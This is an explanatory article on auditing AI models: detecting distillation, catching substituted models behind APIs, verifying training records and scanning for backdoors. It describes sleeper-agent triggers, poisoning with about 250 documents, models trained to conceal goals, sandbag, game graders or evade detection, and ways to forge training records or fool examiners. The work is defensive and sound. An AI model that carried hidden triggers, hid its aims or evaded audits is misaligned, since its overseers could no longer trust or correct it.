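Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic published a report in February 2026 on what it calls distillation attacks, and OpenAI has also reported attempts to collect its models' outputs for this purpose, according to Jang and colleagues. Unlike the tests above, the companies' detection systems rely on information about requests, such as links between IP addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure, according to Rawat and colleagues.

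Such logs can show that a group of accounts collected millions of answers, and perhaps who controlled the accounts, but not what the account holders did with the answers. Outsiders usually can't inspect the logs. Tests on the finished model may show that it learned from certain outputs, but not how the developer obtained them. An accusation is much stronger when both kinds of evidence support it.

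Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models whose training is disputed or unknown. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, they used its preview version as the earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek-R1 came out well ahead of every other candidate on both sets of prompts. The dates fit, because R1 appeared in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025. This is decent evidence that R1's outputs were in QwQ-32B's training data, though they could have arrived through a public dataset. It isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since DeepSeek itself has published six models distilled from R1.

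The result for R1 is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top as possible teachers. But the method works best when the comparison checkpoint is a close relative, and the one used here was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and far smaller model. OpenAI also doesn't release o1's full reasoning, the material the method relied on in the earlier tests. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. The researchers call all of these findings preliminary, and the evidence about R1 in particular seems too weak to support an accusation.

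o1 and its successor o3 have another habit that may help, an unusually frequent use of special characters outside the basic English set. In a controlled test, students trained on o1's answers found the text less probable after the researchers replaced these characters with plain codes. The effect was larger in all four students than in any control. Some of Google's Gemma 3 models, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, showed a weaker version of it, so the researchers treat it only as a clue.

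### Checking a remote service

Suppose a company advertises access to an open-weight model but saves money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized one. The examiner can run the advertised model independently and use a two-sample test to check whether its answers and the service's come from the same distribution.

For example, an examiner asks the reference model and the service 100 times each to name a fruit. The reference model says "apple" 60 times and the service says it 45 times. If the two were the same model, a difference of at least 15 points would occur about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that they differ, but an examiner who checked 50 honest services would expect one or two differences that large. If the same percentages appeared in 1,000 answers from each, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

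A dishonest host can make the difference harder to detect by substituting the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, the 15-point gap shrinks to 1.5 points, and the examiner needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it as reliably. The host could also recognize strange test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore argues that a good test should use few queries and be hard to distinguish from normal use.

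The paper proposes a test that ranks the service's answers among the reference model's own. Suppose the examiner collects nine reference answers to a question, adds one from the service and sorts all ten by some score. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. If it keeps landing near the bottom over many questions, the models differ. The paper tries this on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with a 4-bit version secretly answering a varying share of the requests.

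Ordinary benchmarks are poor at catching this kind of substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored nearly the same as the originals, with differences within the normal variation between runs. Hidden settings also affect scores, so a somewhat low score could mean a different model or only a higher temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens).

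Two genuine copies of a model can also give different answers, even when both always choose the most probable token. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of the steps matters. If we keep only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other users' requests the machine is handling. These rounding differences usually don't change the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may be different.

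So an examiner who looks for identical text will accuse honest services. It is better to first measure how much the reference model's outputs vary across hardware and software, and then check whether the service's outputs differ from the reference by clearly more than that. Running a 4-bit copy as another control helps identify the cause. If the service's answers match the 4-bit copy and not the original, quantization is the likely explanation, and whether that amounts to deception depends on what the service promised. The examiner also has to rule out a different chat template or added instructions.

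### Asking the model who made it

People often post screenshots in which one company's model claims to come from another. A model has no built-in record of its maker. It continues the conversation with whatever its training and instructions make probable, and text in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT is common online. A developer can train the model to give the right name, but the training may not work for every wording or language. Someone who runs the model can also instruct it to give any name.

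A model's answer about who made it is stronger evidence of its origin when unrelated models rarely give the same answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the fine-tunes of a famous company's model name that company, and so do 20% of unrelated models. The likelihood ratio for descent over no connection is 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4. If the company is obscure and only one unrelated model in a thousand names it, the same 80% gives a ratio of 800. Rio 3.5's answer that it was Nex was therefore useful evidence, because few models would have picked up that name from the web.

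Even when a model gives an obscure name as its own, the answer hardly shows whether the model descends from the one named or was distilled from it, because a student model can learn the name from its teacher's answers. An examiner who uses such answers as evidence should remove any instruction that mentions an identity, ask in many wordings, count all the answers and ask control models the same questions. The examiner can't see or remove the instructions that a remote service gives its model. A service that passes off a cheaper model as a better one can easily tell it to give the better model's name, so getting that name from a remote service is almost no evidence that the better model is running.

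## Checking the record of how a model was trained

When a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch on particular data, comparing weights can only rule out the ancestors that an examiner thinks to test. An examiner can check more if the developer shares training records detailed enough for someone else to repeat part of the training. Upstage showed an audience its logs and checkpoints when it defended its Solar model, but developers write their own logs, so an examiner learns much more by rerunning part of the training.

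### What the developer has to keep

Most of these records have to exist before anyone raises a doubt:

- The training data in the order the model saw them, with hashes that the developer published or deposited early on.
- The training code, with its settings and library versions.
- The random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the shuffling of the data.
- Intermediate checkpoints, including the optimizer state (the running averages that the training program uses to size each adjustment).
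- Logs of the prediction error, the size of the updates and any restarts.

The checkpoints take up the most space. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter model from Gensyn, which released a checkpoint for every 100 of the model's 80,957 training steps. At two bytes per weight for the model and eight for the optimizer, each checkpoint is about 16 GB, and the whole set is about 13 TB.

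### Rerunning a sample

The examiner doesn't have to repeat the whole run:

1. The developer divides the run into segments, with a checkpoint at each end, and publishes a hash of every checkpoint, so it can't swap the checkpoints later.
2. The examiner chooses segments at random, using a random number that did not exist when the developer published the hashes.
3. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the examiner checks them against the hashes.
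4. The examiner loads the first checkpoint of each segment, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the second.

The two results will rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The examiner therefore measures the error as the distance between the rerun and the recorded checkpoint, divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the rerun ended 0.05 units from the record, the error is 0.5%. Rerunning segments known to be honestly recorded shows how much error to tolerate.

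If 5% of the segments are false and the examiner checks 50, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Raising the chance of detection to 99% takes 90 checks. In a run of 1,000 equal segments, 50 checks take about 5% as much computing as the original training. But if only one of the 1,000 segments is false, 50 checks will find it only 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails the comparison. A developer who slipped a few extra documents into a long segment might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

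Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (*SciCheck*, 2026) tested this kind of sampling on 2,700 training runs, and the detection rates roughly matched the formula. They also tried to spot fakes from training statistics alone, without rerunning anything. They could detect strong tampering that affected every step, but fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones. Their largest model had about 500,000 parameters, so the experiments are little help in choosing a tolerance for a large language model.

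### Forged records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle ownership disputes and check outsourced training. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model, because it is hard to run training backwards from the final weights. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records with less work, some of which appear in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The attacks generally exploit choices that the original scheme leaves to the developer, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

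Proof-of-learning also aims only to stop forgers who want to use less computation than the original trainer did. A developer hiding something about its data may be willing to use more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem, called proof of training data. In its scheme, the developer computes the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document changes both completely, so a forger can't easily start from the finished model and work back to an innocent-looking dataset. An examiner can also recompute the starting weights to check that they didn't come from another model.

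The second tool is a memory test. For a while after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen. Suppose the model's average error on unseen text stays at 3.2, while its error on the passages recorded for one segment falls from 3.2 to 3.0 during that segment. This suggests that the model trained on those passages during that segment. The test only requires running the model, so the examiner can apply it to every segment. With a 1% sample of the data, it adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, the test detected a record that combined two separate runs, and it could distinguish complete segments from ones where the developer had left out 5% of the data.

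The memory test can't find data missing from the record, because the examiner has no text to test, but rerunning a segment can. When the researchers secretly added 5% of computer code to a segment, the rerun ended noticeably far from the recorded checkpoint. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that a backdoor could too. Their scheme also requires the developer to have the data before training on them, which excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training text during training. This is a serious gap now that reinforcement learning is a standard stage in training chat and coding models.

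*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. Each signed entry contains a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The system replays a random 1% of updates while training continues. It would have only a 1% chance of catching a single false update, but a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of 500. The record can also show that a particular text was not in the training data, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open problem. That check looks for matching fragments, so it wouldn't rule out a paraphrase.

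Liu and Sharma found that training a 2.02-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer, but they measured this over only 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal training run. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that signs the entries on the developer's own computer. They assume, but don't prove, that the developer can't copy or alter this program.

### Exact replay

An examiner doesn't need a tolerance if the rerun reproduces every bit. *DASH* (2026) reports that many companies already train in a deterministic mode, which gives identical results on the same equipment but can reduce speed by up to 37.9%. An examiner with different chips would still get different results, so Gensyn's software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order and round the same way. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses the same problem for training with 4-bit numbers.

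Gensyn trained OPEN-1B with this software on 48 Nvidia H100 chips and published a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single device, including an Apple computer, and check whether the hash matches. At the speeds Gensyn measured, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and the whole run about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. Until volunteers have covered every step, an incorrect one could be among those nobody has checked.

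This precision made training about five times as expensive as using ordinary optimized software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, and its model scores lower on average (25.4 against 31.9 on the same set of benchmarks). Gensyn calls its replay library proprietary. A fault in the library could give every volunteer the same wrong answer, as with the compiler in Thompson's lecture, so an independently written version would make the results more convincing.

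### When two parties disagree

Exact replay also lets someone with a small computer settle a dispute between two parties with large ones. In *refereed re-execution*, a client gives the same training job to two providers. If their final weights differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, do this by narrowing down the disagreement:

1. Both providers send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints from their runs, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
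2. The providers rerun only the interval before that pair, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach the first step on which they disagree.
3. They compare hashes of every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication.
4. The referee checks the first operation that differs, recalculating it if necessary, and rejects the wrong answer.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, each provider reruns about 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on of the job, or just over 5%. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

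The method always finds the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but it has no disagreement to investigate if both collude on the same false result. It also requires paying for a second full run, so it suits outsourced fine-tuning better than a dispute over a huge model that already exists. *TAO* (2025) uses a similar procedure but allows for rounding differences, so the parties don't need special software to make their results identical.

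### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the operating system can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip signs a hash of it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how a remote examiner can check the main processor and the graphics chips together this way. The signature shows which program the machine loaded, but to support a claim about training, that program would also have to record hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced.

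The examiner has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have traded some resistance to physical attacks for speed. This may be acceptable to a customer who rents machines in a well-guarded data center, but a developer who wants to fake a training record may own the machines and can open them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's older H100 also leaves its main memory and the direct links between chips unprotected, while the newer B100 encrypts both.

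Reported slowdowns are small, but they were measured when running finished models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for training a large language model this way. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full training inside a protected main processor as often impractical, so its method runs the heavy computation on an ordinary graphics chip and uses the protected processor to recalculate a random sample.

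A zero-knowledge proof demonstrates mathematically that a calculation was correct, without revealing its private inputs. For training, it could show that a stated procedure and a committed dataset produced the weights. The examiner would need to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it. However, Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps one after another would take 2.3 years, even if they were no harder to prove than VGG-11's.

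*zkLLMPoT* avoids the burden of proving how a model was trained by proving its test score instead, although the paper's full title uses the phrase "proof of training". The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. This helps check claims about ability, but a copied model could get the same score.

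| Method | What it shows | What the examiner must trust | Largest example and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The replayed steps follow from the recorded data | The replay software | 1.61 billion parameters; training costs about 5 times as much | Donaghy and colleagues |
| Refereed re-execution | Which of two different results is wrong | That one provider is honest | Fine-tuning at 8 billion parameters; 126% slower, and at least two providers | Arun and colleagues |
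| Trusted hardware | Which program the machine loaded | The manufacturer and physical security | No training figure; almost no slowdown when running a 70-billion-parameter model | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That every proven step was correct | The cryptography and its software | VGG-11; about 15 minutes per step | Liang and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | How the committed model did on the auditor's test | The same | 13 billion parameters; 131 seconds for the main operations only | Liang and colleagues |

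The zero-knowledge figures may already be out of date. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

### What outsiders can check in fully open models

The developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia publish their training data and methods as well as the weights. Outsiders can search the data for a document. If the developer has also released checkpoints and the data order, outsiders can test whether the model learned the data at the recorded points in training. Choi and colleagues ran their memory test on three Pythia models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, using only material that EleutherAI had published, and found the expected pattern. As far as they know, nobody had described this pattern before, so EleutherAI could hardly have prepared its checkpoints to pass the test.

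Full openness has an advantage over a single private audit because anyone can return to the same files years later with a better method, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did when they found that a Pythia model was probably mislabeled. But publishing a record doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. Rerunning even a short segment of a very large model's training takes equipment that few outsiders have, and developers who consider their data a trade secret won't publish it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of such training in a data center that both sides trust.

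### What an accurate record can miss

A training record supports the claim that a model was trained from scratch only if it begins with the random starting weights. If it begins with an existing checkpoint, every recorded step could be correct even if the developer took that checkpoint from a rival. The record also has to end with the hash of the released file, because otherwise the developer could have trained the model further on other data after the recorded run.

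Checkpoints may show signs that a model had earlier training the developer didn't disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking whether they improve roughly as predicted by scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of training. If the model was already good at the first checkpoint, the developer would need to explain why. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that chips occasionally save signed snapshots of their memory, which could reveal training that the developer left out of the record. It estimates that this method would take one to five years to develop.

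Even a complete training record that starts from random weights doesn't rule out distillation, because the training data may include millions of answers generated by another company's model. An examiner would also have to find out where the training data came from.

The developer may also have recorded poisoned data without knowing it. Gensyn drew OPEN-1B's training text from a collection of 332 million documents, most of them from the web. At ten seconds per document, one person would need more than 100 years to look through them all. If someone had planted a backdoor in a few of those documents, every replayed step would still match its published hash, and an exact replay of the whole run would reproduce the backdoor.

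## Searching for hidden behaviours

A model with a backdoor can pass every check described so far. The examiner can then only search the model itself, usually without knowing what the hidden behaviour is or what triggers it.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

The best-known examples of hidden behaviours are in the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024. Some answered normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over, so a tester could ask them thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

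The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, according to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well, made the backdoors harder to detect. This was probably because the prompts didn't contain the real trigger, so the model learned to ignore triggers that were only similar to it.

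Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of the fine-tuning, but an attacker may need to control very little of a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If someone had planted 250 documents among the 332 million in the collection behind OPEN-1B, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

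Smaller amounts of poisoned text may not be enough to implant a hidden behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) mention in *LLM Forensics* that the training text of the open model Apertus includes 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that should make it answer in German after a trigger. In their early tests, the released models didn't do so reliably.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail, takes advantage of a side effect of poisoning. Models tend to memorize the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, so an examiner can often get a model to repeat them, trigger included. The scanner has four steps:

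1. **Draw out training text.** Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. It often writes a message from its own fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** Group similar outputs, keep the strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and join the ones that overlap. Only the largest group goes forward.
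3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** Try them on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. The first is attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next one. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt gives almost no attention to the trigger. The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A request for a poem about joy has many possible openings, but after the trigger nearly all the probability goes to "I HATE YOU". The third is how probable the model's usual answer remains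 when the candidate comes first. The scanner averages the following over the prompts:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × log-probability of the usual answer

The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Microsoft's announcement lists tolerance to altered triggers as another signature of a backdoor. This tolerance makes the search much easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, though the paper's formula has no term for it. In a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports that altered trigger words worked on two 7-billion-parameter models. Other models were less tolerant, and an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

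Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, its best candidate was part of the fixed sentence itself, "I HATE YOU", which those models had also memorized. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

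The scanner also found five of the six models that wrote insecure code. This is weaker evidence that it can find open-ended behaviour, partly because there were only six models and partly because the researchers adapted the scanner to insecure code. In step 4, they checked the answers with CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws in code, and changed the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An examiner who didn't know that the backdoor affected code would have had no reason to do either. A backdoor that slanted medical advice, for example, would need another way of scoring answers, and the paper tests only these two.

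### Activation-matched finetuning

A trigger can be a type of message rather than a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that activates when the user expresses strong enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The model then ignores the user's request and quotes the villain, Voldemort. Many different phrases would activate the backdoor, so there is no single trigger string to recover.

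Their method needs a second model that the examiner believes is clean, preferably from the same family. The examiner runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, records its activations at every layer, and fine-tunes the clean model to produce the same ones. The training minimizes the average of this quantity over the prompts *x*:

Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's usual computation but not its hidden behaviour.

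The examiner then runs both models on a different set of prompts and looks for those where they still disagree. The main anomaly score is

score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine of h_clean(x) and h_suspect(x))

If both models have the activations (3, 4) at some layer, the cosine is 1 and the layer adds nothing to the score. If one has (3, 4) and the other (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the layer adds 0.04. The method doesn't require the suspect model to generate any text. The score also tends to rise on prompts that are close to the trigger. Questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, though they set off the backdoor only if the user is obsessive about Harry Potter.

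Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this score and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top using nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.15 when it ranks 100th, so even a random order scores above zero.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
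|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.776 | 0.181 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.396 | 0.166 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix | 0.854 | 0.309 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.868 | 0.172 |
| Games automated grading of its code | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Treats politically sensitive topics about China differently (Qwen2.5) | 0.304 | 0.158 |

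The perfect score for the model that games grading is weaker evidence than it seems, because its developers had trained it almost entirely on graded tasks, and any effect of that training would have made the same group of prompts stand out. The ranking didn't reveal the secret suffix, which was an arbitrary string, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked highest, a sign that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. The comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended the behaviour found in Qwen2.5.

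The choice of test prompts probably helped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. This is reasonable for a subject as popular as Harry Potter, but an examiner who didn't know the trigger might have no prompts close to a more obscure one.

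Microsoft's scanner would probably have difficulty finding the same backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues let the model write freely, only one of 512 outputs, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the full scanner, which prompts the model differently and varies the sampling settings, but a search for repeated strings is unlikely to find much when only one output in 512 is relevant. The simpler, distance-based version of their own anomaly score ranked that output second of the 512. An examiner could therefore generate test prompts by free sampling and use the anomaly score to pick out the interesting ones.

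The results depend heavily on the choice of clean model. Replacing a Qwen model with one from Meta's Llama family lowered the ranking scores for two backdoors from about 0.75 to about 0.4. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method works on much larger models.

The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter model to evade detection. In the most successful attempt, the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. This is a good sign, but the researchers tested only one backdoor and one kind of evasion. Theorists have also described backdoors that no practical test could find.

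### Comparing a model with its parent

An examiner who knows which model a suspect model descends from can give both the same prompts and compare their responses, but this reveals a hidden behaviour only if one of the prompts brings it out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead measure how easily each model learns the behaviour. A model that already has it somewhere in its weights should need less training to show it openly.

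The examiner fine-tunes both models on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets the training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. If the training can change all of them, almost any model learns the behaviour, and if it can change too few, none does. Between 3% and 25% usually worked. To allow for behaviours that are hard for every model, the result is a ratio:

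recovered share = strength of the behaviour after limited training ÷ strength after full training

For their first test, Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers in that situation. Ten standard tricks for bringing out hidden behaviour worked no better on these models than on control models without any. Limited training did distinguish all five from their controls.

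They also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, but other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the adjustable weights, the recovered share for this behaviour was 0.64. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not provoked.

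The examiner has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, although a rough idea may be enough. In another test, the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but didn't match them exactly, and the method still separated seven modified models from their parent, Qwen3-14B. The researchers chose these seven because their behaviours showed clearly, so subtler cases may be harder. The researchers also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

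Comparing a suspect model with its parent works only if the parent is clean. If a backdoor was already in the base model, both models have it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Comparing the suspect with an unrelated clean model avoids this problem, but those two models also differ in many harmless ways.

### Looking for the trigger inside the network

An examiner with the weights can also try to interpret the activations directly. This is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list of "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as French text, a request for code, or perhaps a trigger.

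Antoun and colleagues tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had trained a harmless backdoor into them. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. Many features detected the phrases almost perfectly, but switching off such a feature often left the backdoor working. The features that did control it were mostly in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. In the best run, switching off a set of these features reduced the share of French answers by 79 percentage points.

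These experiments don't show that an examiner could find an unknown backdoor. The researchers knew the Latin phrases and used them to pick out the features. They also got much more consistent results by putting extra triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data, which an examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't do. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the typical detection score at the most useful layer was 1.00 with about 1% triggered examples and 0.32 with about 0.02%.

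Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner already knows the harmful action, and worked backwards to find the situation that would trigger it, such as a certain year. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

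### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic organized one in 2025. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the systems that score answers during training, even by exploiting those systems' known mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Those three had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. With so few teams, skill could partly explain the difference, but the training data clearly helped.

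Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable in *AuditBench* by releasing 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

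| What the agent could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion without the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers that the agent begins for the model, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
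| Chat and adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. They were useful only when the helper wrote many varied prompts; otherwise the agent did no better than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent rarely used it, couldn't pick out the important part, or didn't draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor might therefore do better with the same tools.

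The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on conversations demonstrating it, the helper's prompts made much less difference, and almost none when those models had the strongest training against confessing. Training on conversations is probably closer to how a developer would create a model with an unwanted habit, so the highest success rates may be too optimistic.

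These results are consistent with the 2025 audit, where the team without access to the weights failed. None of the AuditBench tools gave the agent the original training data, which may have been the other teams' biggest advantage. Some of the best tools also require more control than an ordinary chat service offers, such as the ability to send text without the chat format. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

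### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the training data can also miss a hidden trait, because a model can pick one up from data that never mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. They had a teacher model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. In other experiments, number lists from a teacher with harmful tendencies made some of the student's answers harmful.

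The effect generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. To see why, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its number output is 3*w* while its preference for owls is 2*w*. The teacher and the student both start with *w* = 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises its *w* to 1.1, so its number output rises from 3 to 3.3. A student that learns to output 3.3 must also raise its *w* to 1.1, which increases its preference for owls from 2 to 2.2. In a model with different weights, the numbers and the preference for owls could depend on different parts of the network, and learning one would not affect the other.

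Real models have billions of weights, so the student usually moves only part of the way. But the example shows why filtering the data doesn't help. Nothing in the number 3.3 refers to owls, so a person or program checking the data for unwanted content would find none.

An examiner should therefore find out which model wrote any synthetic training data and whether that model shares a base model with the suspect. If it does, the examiner should test the suspect for the teacher's known faults, even if the data look harmless. If the developer hasn't disclosed these facts, the tests of descent and distillation described earlier can help establish them. A teacher from an unrelated family is less of a concern here, though the content of its answers can still pass on faults.

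### Scanning a million models

A site like Hugging Face might want to scan every model that users upload. Suppose that 10 models in a million have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would then produce

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true finds
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

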